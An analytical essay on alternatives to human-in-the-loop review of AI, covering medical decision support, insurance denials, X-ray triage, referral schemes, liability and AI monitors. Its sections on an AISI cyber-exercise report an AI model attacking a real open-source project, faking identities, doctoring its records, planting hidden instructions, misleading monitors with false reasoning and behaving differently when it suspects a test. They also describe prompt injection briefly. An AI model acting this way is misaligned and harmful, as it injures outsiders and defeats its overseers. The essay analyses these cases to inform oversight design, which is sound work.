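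Clinicians' responses to the warnings may explain part of the result. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 of the 1,000. They had not examined the patients, and a clinician may have known something that never reached the notes, but such information seems unlikely to have justified most of the departures from the advice. The trial had no group treated on the AI's advice alone, so it cannot show how much better patients would have done if clinicians had always followed it.

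### Applying the break-even condition

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to calculate whether doctors improved on an AI system. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the answer from a system called CORA, along with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could change their own answers.

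The physicians were right 70.8% of the time on their own and 82.6% with CORA. By the study's counts, CORA alone was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

The physicians avoided 31 of CORA's 92 errors (34%) but gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right (10.4%). At those rates, a physician's involvement reduces errors only if the system errs in more than about 24% of cases. CORA erred in 12.5%, and the physicians' involvement raised the error rate to 17.4%.

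Chanda and colleagues describe a different problem, in which a cited passage about the right disease could make a wrong answer look proven. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept it in 23 of 25 cases if none of the passages seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomize the quality of the citations.

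But physicians erred more often by trusting CORA too little than by trusting it too much. They switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one 17 times. In 61 cases they started with a wrong answer, saw CORA's right one and still finished wrong. Agarwal and colleagues found the same underweighting of AI advice in radiologists.

The questions came from medical examinations, so physicians had no patient to talk to and no private information to add. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a fairly weak model that a hospital could run on its own computers. With GPT-5, CORA answered about 93% of a larger set of these questions correctly. If physicians treated its answers as they treated those of the weaker model, they would raise the error rate from about 7% to about 14%.

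### Losing the skill to check

Doctors may also become worse at catching errors as they use AI software. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark them on the screen. In one trial of 685 patients, the software raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, according to Sánchez.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres had performed without AI, some in the three months before the centres began using it routinely and some in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% after. Bainbridge expected a similar decline in skill among plant operators who no longer ran the plant by hand, though this one came much faster than most people would have guessed.

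The study compared doctors' unaided performance in two periods, and did not measure AI alone or doctors using AI. It also did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have chosen to use the software on the patients who seemed most likely to have them. If the loss of skill is real, it makes little difference to patients whose doctors have working software. But it is a serious problem for a rule that relies on doctors to notice what the software misses, because doctors working under that rule would gradually lose the skill it requires.

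### The FDA's guidance of 2022 and 2026

Under section 3060, American law exempts some clinical decision support software from device regulation if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In September 2022 the FDA issued guidance that interpreted the exemption narrowly. To qualify, software had to offer a list of options. The FDA cited automation bias as the reason, because it thought doctors were more likely to accept an answer uncritically if they were given only one or were pressed for time. It also advised makers to describe in plain language how the software worked, what data it was based on and how well it had done in tests.

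Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that some of these conditions had no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The law firm Frier Levitt describes a related complaint that developers had to invent alternatives when clinical guidelines identified one best treatment.

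On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its guidance on clinical decision support software. Software may now give a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions for the exemption. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency did not define that phrase. The software's maker will therefore often decide whether any alternative is worth showing. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the FDA has only chosen not to enforce the rules against such software and can later decide to enforce them against a particular product.

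| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Not exempt | FDA does not enforce device rules if only one option is appropriate |
| Independent review by the doctor | Required by statute | Still required by statute |
| Image analysis | Regulated as a device | Regulated as a device |

The revision is incremental, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says, but it removes a precaution against automation bias and leaves more to the doctor's review, which the evidence does not show to be reliable. CORA gave physicians an answer and the passages behind it, which is much of what independent review calls for, yet the passages sometimes led physicians to abandon correct answers. Training may not solve the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial in which a language model's wrong advice misled even physicians who had been taught about AI's weaknesses.

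No strong evidence supported the old precaution. Even when software lists five options, a doctor who trusts it will tend to pick the first. Neither version of the guidance makes the exemption depend on a test of whether doctors catch the software's errors.

### State laws on insurance denials

American health insurers use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use software to help with these decisions, but only a physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must also use the patient's own history, not only data about groups.

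The bill's author, state senator Josh Becker, said that AI should never replace the expertise and judgment of physicians, because an algorithm could not fully know a patient's history and needs. Few drafters of a human-in-the-loop requirement have stated the operator-superiority assumption so directly. The law itself, however, lets software approve a request without human review, which would make little sense if legislators had simply thought that doctors judge better. The European Commission gave a similar example in 1992, of a bank that reviews only refused loans. In both cases, the human reviewer is there to protect the applicant from a wrongful refusal.

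A doctor's signature offers little protection if the doctor does not read the file. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims that a program had flagged over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. SB 1120 requires a competent person to make the decision but sets no minimum time for it.

Other states have passed similar laws. Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited automated systems from making these denials, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 comes closest to dealing with the Cigna problem, because it requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

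### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah, by contrast, announced a trial in January 2026 in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor's approval. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances such as opioids. The patient answers questions about symptoms and side effects, and the software either renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor.

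At the start of the trial, doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software could issue renewals in that class on its own. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance for the system, as IDx-DR's maker had done. Utah allowed the trial through a temporary exemption from its usual rules, without changing who may prescribe in the state.

To support its case, the company reported that its software's treatment plans had matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, so it cannot show that the software is better than a doctor or reveal mistakes that both make. It also comes from urgent care, not prescription renewals. A renewal is usually easier than a diagnosis because a doctor has already chosen the drug, but the rare patient who should stop taking it may be hard to tell from the others.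 Even if none of the 250 reviewed cases contained a dangerous renewal, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 80.

Part of the argument for the trial is that, without it, patients who cannot get an appointment may run out of their medicine, and a doctor's office may renew a routine prescription with little review.

### X-rays that no radiologist reads

In 2022, Europe allowed software to report some X-rays by itself, when ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, was certified for sale in the European Union. The program writes the reports for chest X-rays that it rates as almost certainly normal and sends all the others to a radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues note that approved AI tools in the United States typically support a clinician's decision and do not operate alone.

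In 2023, Louis Plesner and colleagues in Denmark tested ChestLink on 1,529 patients' X-rays, which radiologists had already reported on. Other radiologists re-examined the images to establish which were abnormal.

| | ChestLink | Original radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays recognised, out of 1,100 | 1,090 | 795 |
| Critical abnormalities recognised, out of 617 | 616 | 577 |

ChestLink missed far fewer abnormalities because it cleared an X-ray only when it rated the image as almost certainly normal. It cleared 130, of which 120 were normal, and left more than nine in ten to people. The comparison shows that the software can recognise a small group of patients for whom a human reader has little to add, but not that it reads X-rays better than radiologists, since a program that cleared no X-rays would not have missed any abnormalities. The study used old images and did not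 follow what happened to patients whose X-rays only the software had read.

When Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to medical devices, it won't necessarily stop hospitals from letting software clear X-rays without a radiologist reading each one. A hospital could oversee the software by having radiologists recheck a sample of the cleared X-rays.

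## What could replace a person in the loop

A radiologist adds little accuracy by rereading X-rays that software already clears reliably. Someone may still need the power to reject the software's result, and some reasons for this grow stronger as machines become more capable.

### Why a person might keep authority over a better machine

A program that reads scans accurately in tests may become less accurate if a hospital replaces its scanner or a new disease appears. A doctor who usually reads scans less accurately than the program may still notice the change and stop relying on the program.

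An opponent can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Someone who finds an input that fools a program can use it against every copy, so a program that errs in 1% of ordinary cases may err in nearly all the cases an opponent creates. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will read. A person reading the same page would probably ignore them. People have different weaknesses, such as falling for false identities, so an attacker who faces both a person and a machine has to fool both. The person therefore helps even if they have more weaknesses than the machine.

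When a state kills, arrests or detains someone, people also want to know who had the authority to do it. Voters can remove an official and courts can punish one, but they can't do either to a program, however accurate it is. Green accepts that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context, but he thinks a general right to a human decision may be unwise. The responsible person could be the commander or police chief who decided to use the machine.

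The last argument concerns a machine's aims. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four things an effective overseer needs: the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. A machine may far surpass people at gathering facts and acting on them without anything like fitting intentions. Accuracy tests mostly measure skill, so they can miss this lack.

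### The attack on an open-source project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI let them use the real internet to download tools and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went much further than AISI expected. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and when someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions for other AI tools to find. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

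AISI ran the exercise 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. Nobody had told the model to deceive people or not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the task had no legitimate solution. That does not fully explain the behaviour, because the model also acted this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

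In October, AISI (2026) published an account of the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as people intend and respects the limits they set. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the moment before the attack in a simulation. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four such edits, when asked directly, the model usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and harm a real person. Even with 16 edits, it attacked in every trial. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 trials.

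The model often gave bad arguments for its actions. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues found that all the clearly invalid arguments favoured concluding that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They suspect that the model's training had favoured completing tasks, but they lacked the information to confirm this.

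The model could already recognise the attack as harmful when someone asked, so more skill would not have solved this problem. The maintainer was in the loop and did not need to be a better programmer than Mythos 5 to stop the attack.

This is a strong example of why human approval is valuable, but it does not show that approval is reliable. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A maintainer who had to approve hundreds of AI-written changes a day might have missed this one. The argument also applies mainly to systems with wide freedom to act, since a program that only grades photographs of the retina can be wrong but cannot make up people to vouch for it.

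### Authorisation by measured performance

A regulator can let a machine act alone if it does well enough in tests, then keep auditing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the people in such an arrangement as "over the loop", because they set objectives and review overall performance without approving or watching individual decisions. The FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR and California's permits for driverless taxis work in a similar way.

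If human reviewers remain, the tests should cover them too. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to qualify AI agents for use in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state as an assumption. Regulators also need a way to handle software that changes after approval. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes the FDA's solution, a plan in which the maker sets out its intended changes in advance, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks.

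The evidence for this approach is strongest where errors are common enough to count and someone can establish the right answer. Suppose an auditor checks 500 random decisions a month. If the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the auditor will typically find about 20 errors instead of 10, and would probably notice the change. If catastrophic errors double from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, most monthly samples will contain none, both before and after the change. Bail decisions are also hard to audit, for the same reason that the judges' overrides were hard to study.

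A machine may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

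A regulator can reduce this problem by auditing ordinary work, which gives the model fewer clues. But audits do not undo the harm they find, so this alternative suits frequent decisions with limited consequences better than rare, irreversible ones.

### Making institutions justify the algorithm and its oversight

Green would make a government agency justify both an algorithm and any human oversight of it before using either:

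1. The agency checks whether the use is unacceptable in principle. Green would ban police facial recognition and predictive policing outright, because better accuracy would not make them just.
2. It considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm must have passed rigorous tests, and outsiders must be able to examine its code and training data.
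3. If people will work with the algorithm, the agency tests them together, starting with laypeople and then using practitioners.
4. It plans how to monitor the arrangement in use, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.
5. It publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it.

Under this scheme, an algorithm could make decisions largely alone if it is trustworthy and the decisions need little discretion. People would decide alone where the algorithm is untrustworthy and discretion matters. In mixed cases, people would decide unless tests showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

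Green's own research shows what such a test can reveal. In a 2019 experiment described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Green and Yiling Chen gave people pretrial case files with or without a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. An agency with these results would have struggled to justify giving its staff the score.

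The scheme would also make it harder for leaders to blame their staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the software blamed its users too. The chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the software into use.

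Parts of the procedure already exist. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology, and American federal agencies must invite public comments on new regulations. Green does not report a trial of the whole procedure, and tests before adoption can mislead, as they did with mammography software. Elected councillors may approve a system that mostly harms people who did not vote for them. Green's rules also keep decisions with people where discretion matters, but don't require comparable proof that people use it well, and most of the bail judges in Angelova's study did not.

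### Design limits and command decisions

People can control a machine before it acts by restricting what it can do. AISI adopted this approach after the July incident, writing that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries." It now requires staff to justify giving a model internet access and is building finer controls over which parts of the network a model can reach.

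*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends similar limits for agents that use computers, including lists of permitted actions, isolated browsers and narrow access rights. For example, a company could give a travel-booking agent a payment card that works only with airlines and has a £500 limit. The agent might still book the wrong flight, but it could not empty the company's account. A person should also be able to pause the agent, withdraw its access and restore a safe state.

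Limits of this kind are much stronger than written instructions. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite text telling it not to, although the researchers had put that text in its summary of earlier work, not in the operator's instructions. A blocked connection would have kept it from reaching the project, whatever it concluded about the maintainer.

In war, a commander can limit a weapon's area, duration and type of target, as the Geneva experts' 2025 draft proposed. The Senate's draft law would add a power to intervene after launch. But an official policy does not guarantee that engineers build these controls. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's software-buying rules to a hypothetical AI targeting program. The program's manager had to follow the Pentagon's policy on responsible AI, but the buying rules had no fixed step for checking,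 before the execution phase, that human oversight was technically possible.

Design limits fail when designers do not foresee how a machine might use what they allow. AISI gave models internet access so they could download tools, and Mythos 5 used it to contact strangers. Tighter limits also have drawbacks, since AISI had wanted to learn what a capable attacker could do with an ordinary connection. A machine may also choose badly within its limits. For example, a drone confined to one valley may still mistake a farmer for a fighter.

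### Sending only the uncertain cases to a person

A program can also decide the cases in which it is confident and refer the rest to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction or deferral. Unlike in ordinary human review, the person never sees most of the cases.

Suppose a program would misread 4% of 10,000 scans, and a doctor would misread 8% of them. The hospital sends the doctor the 1,000 scans for which the program's confidence is lowest. If that confidence is reliable, the program's errors will be concentrated in those scans. Say it would misread 250 of them and only 150 of the other 9,000. The referred scans are hard for the doctor too, who misreads 15% of them.

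| Arrangement | Scans the doctor reads | Program's errors | Doctor's errors | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 0 | 400 | 0 | 4.0% |
| Doctor alone | 10,000 | 0 | 800 | 8.0% |
| Referral with reliable confidence | 1,000 | 150 | 150 | 3.0% |
| Referral with uninformative confidence | 1,000 | 360 | 80 | 4.4% |

If the program's confidence is reliable, the hospital makes fewer errors than either the program or the doctor would alone, and the doctor reads 90% fewer scans. The saving in time is smaller because the hard scans left to the doctor take longer. If each takes twice as long as an ordinary scan, the time saved is closer to 80%.

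In the last row, the program's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, so the referred scans are in effect a random sample. The program would have got 40 of them wrong, but the doctor gets 80 wrong. The hospital pays for 1,000 readings and makes more errors than the program would alone.

In general, if r is the share of cases referred, k the program's error rate on the cases it keeps and h the person's error rate on the referred cases, then

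total error rate = (1 − r)·k + r·h.

Referral reduces errors only if h is lower than the program's own error rate on the referred cases. This condition is much weaker than requiring the operator to be better than the program overall. The doctor in the example is twice as error-prone as the program overall but still helps, because the doctor's error rate on the referred scans is 15% and the program's is 25%.

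Breast screening offers encouraging evidence. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, researchers applied an AI program to mammograms that Norwegian radiologists had already read. The 70% of examinations with the lowest scores contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers the radiologists had found. If nobody had read those examinations, screening would have missed about one of these cancers for every 6,700 examinations skipped. The 3% with the highest scores contained 344 of the 1,812 cancers that appeared after a clear screening. Radiologists might have found some of these earlier by looking again at high-scoring examinations, although some may not have been visible at the time. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* covers a study that simulated a more cautious rule, which would clear about half of the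 examinations and send the rest to two readers.

Those scores came from a program built for mammography. A chatbot's statement that it is 95% sure is much less useful. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could identify a tumour or other gross abnormality in images from brain scans, and had them report a confidence level with each answer. The researchers then looked for a confidence threshold above which answers could be accepted. For images from patients treated for brain tumours, no threshold kept errors among the accepted answers to 5% for any model, even when the researchers chose it after seeing the results. With a 10% error limit, the best model's answers could be accepted for 24.4% of the images, and the other models' answers for at most 2.5%.

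The best model's confidence depended on which answer it gave, not on whether the answer was right. Across all the images, its confidence averaged 97% when it reported an abnormality, correctly or not, and 90.5% when it reported none. A confidence threshold therefore mostly separated "yes" answers from "no" answers. The study used fairly small open models and single images, so stronger systems may do better.

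The choice of patients also mattered. On scans of healthy volunteers, one model met the 5% error limit without referring anything, because it rarely reported an abnormality. In the tumour patients, it missed more than half of the abnormalities. A hospital that tested its referral rule on healthy people could therefore choose a program that misses a large share of tumours. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites related evidence that a model's confidence can be badly wrong for under-represented conditions even when it looks accurate on average.

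Referral can also change how the person works. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat written cases based on hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. On decisions for which the AI's advice was usually wrong, clinicians were correct 62% of the time without AI and 50% after seeing the advice. When the program hid its advice and displayed a message that it deferred to them, their accuracy partly recovered, but they withheld needed treatment more often than without AI.

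Some clinicians may have assumed that nothing was wrong when the program showed no prediction. Whatever the reason, a hospital cannot assume that doctors will handle referred cases as they did before the program arrived. The experiment also favored referral, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction. A program in actual use would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

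### Appeals to a person afterwards

Another option is to let the machine decide and give the affected person a right to ask for human review, as the GDPR does for many automated decisions. The person gets a hearing and may supply facts the machine lacked.

An appeal corrects only the errors that people report. Suppose a benefits program wrongly refuses 200 applicants. If 30% of them appeal and reviewers reverse 80% of those refusals, 48 people get their benefits and 152 do not. People who wrongly received benefits have no reason to appeal. If a program misses a patient's cancer, the patient does not know there is anything to contest.

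Green notes that people often receive no notice of an automated decision and no real chance to inspect it. In a good appeals system, agencies would therefore have to tell people that a program made the decision, explain the facts it used and give reviewers the time and authority to reverse it. They could also suspend the decision during the appeal, which would matter to someone about to lose a home. Appeals don't help when a decision takes effect at once and nobody can undo it, as in a military attack.

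### Liability for developers

Lawmakers can also make developers pay when their systems cause harm, which gives them a reason to prevent it. American courts often judge negligence with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. If a $20,000 safeguard would remove a 1% chance of a $5 million injury, the expected loss is $50,000 and leaving out the safeguard is negligent.

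Htin argues that the formula fails when the law expects an operator to check a system that detects patterns no person can see. No amount of effort would let a doctor verify such a result, so it makes little sense to ask how much effort was reasonable. Htin would give organisations that use AI the more specific duties of designing work around what people can do and training them on the system's failures. In sentencing, for example, judges might have to record their reasoning before seeing a risk score.

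The developer would have to show that the system was robust. If the system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume negligence unless the developer proved that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Developers and users would both have to monitor the system and report serious failures. Htin reasons that a developer can usually build in safeguards more cheaply than thousands of users can add their own checks.

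Some laws already go in this direction. Htin explains that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that a product caused the harm if technical complexity makes causation excessively difficult for the victim to prove. Texas protects developers who follow a recognised risk framework. This gives companies a clear standard to meet, but if the framework is weak, it may reward good paperwork more than safe products.

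Strict liability would make developers pay for harm even when they are not at fault. Htin rejects it partly because it could discourage innovation and open-source development, and partly because AI systems keep changing after release. But under strict liability, victims would not have to argue about what a reasonable developer would have done, which is a considerable advantage when even the developer cannot explain the failure.

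Either kind of liability depends on someone being able to sue, which is realistic for an injured patient but much less so for the family of a civilian killed in a foreign war. Compensation also comes after the harm, and a large company may treat it as a cost of doing business.

### AI monitors under human supervision

A machine can monitor another machine without the lapses that boredom causes in people, and fast enough to block an action before it takes effect. People then investigate the monitor's alarms and decide how strict it should be. AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block a model's actions during an evaluation. Its general security system raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began.

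As with the Patriot radars, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 will raise about 1,009 alarms, nine of which are real. Reviewers may start dismissing alarms without looking closely, as radiologists may have done with the marks on mammograms. Checking a random sample of unflagged actions would help them estimate what the monitor misses, though rare dangers would seldom appear in the sample.

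A model's false reasoning may also mislead a monitor. Anthropic has investigated separate incidents in which it told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these incidents, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look justified. An agent that plants hidden instructions for other AI tools could also plant them for the monitor.

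One remedy is to judge what an agent does separately from its explanation. AISI discovered the July attack because data was leaving its systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. That alarm did not depend on whether the model had described the maintainer as real. Simple alarms like this are harder to defeat with a misleading explanation, but they detect only the warning signs someone thought to include.

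### How the alternatives serve the reasons for human involvement

The table compares the alternatives on the five reasons for keeping a person in the loop.

| Alternative | Better judgment | Accountability | Dignity | Right to contest | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured performance and audits | Strong where errors are frequent and measurable | Regulator and operator answer for the approval | Little | Little | Regulator can withdraw permission, often after harm |
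| Green's institutional review | Tests people and algorithm together | Strong for agency leaders | Bans some uses and keeps people where discretion matters | Public can object before adoption | Can prevent adoption |
| Design limits and command decisions | Prevents some errors, but does not improve choices within the limits | Strong if the commander understands the system | Little, unless the limits exclude human targets | None | Strong against foreseen dangers |
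| Referral of uncertain cases | Strong if confidence is reliable and people do well on referred cases | Unclear for cases the machine keeps | Only for people whose cases are referred | None | Little |
| Appeal to a person | Corrects only reported errors | Reviewer answers for the appeal | Gives the person a hearing | Strong | Little, unless the decision waits for the appeal |
| Developer liability | Indirect, through incentives | Strong where victims can sue | Little | Offers compensation, not a new decision | None |
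| AI monitors supervised by people | Catches some errors, but may share the machine's weaknesses | Weak unless named people answer for the monitor | None | None | Strong if the monitor can block actions in time |
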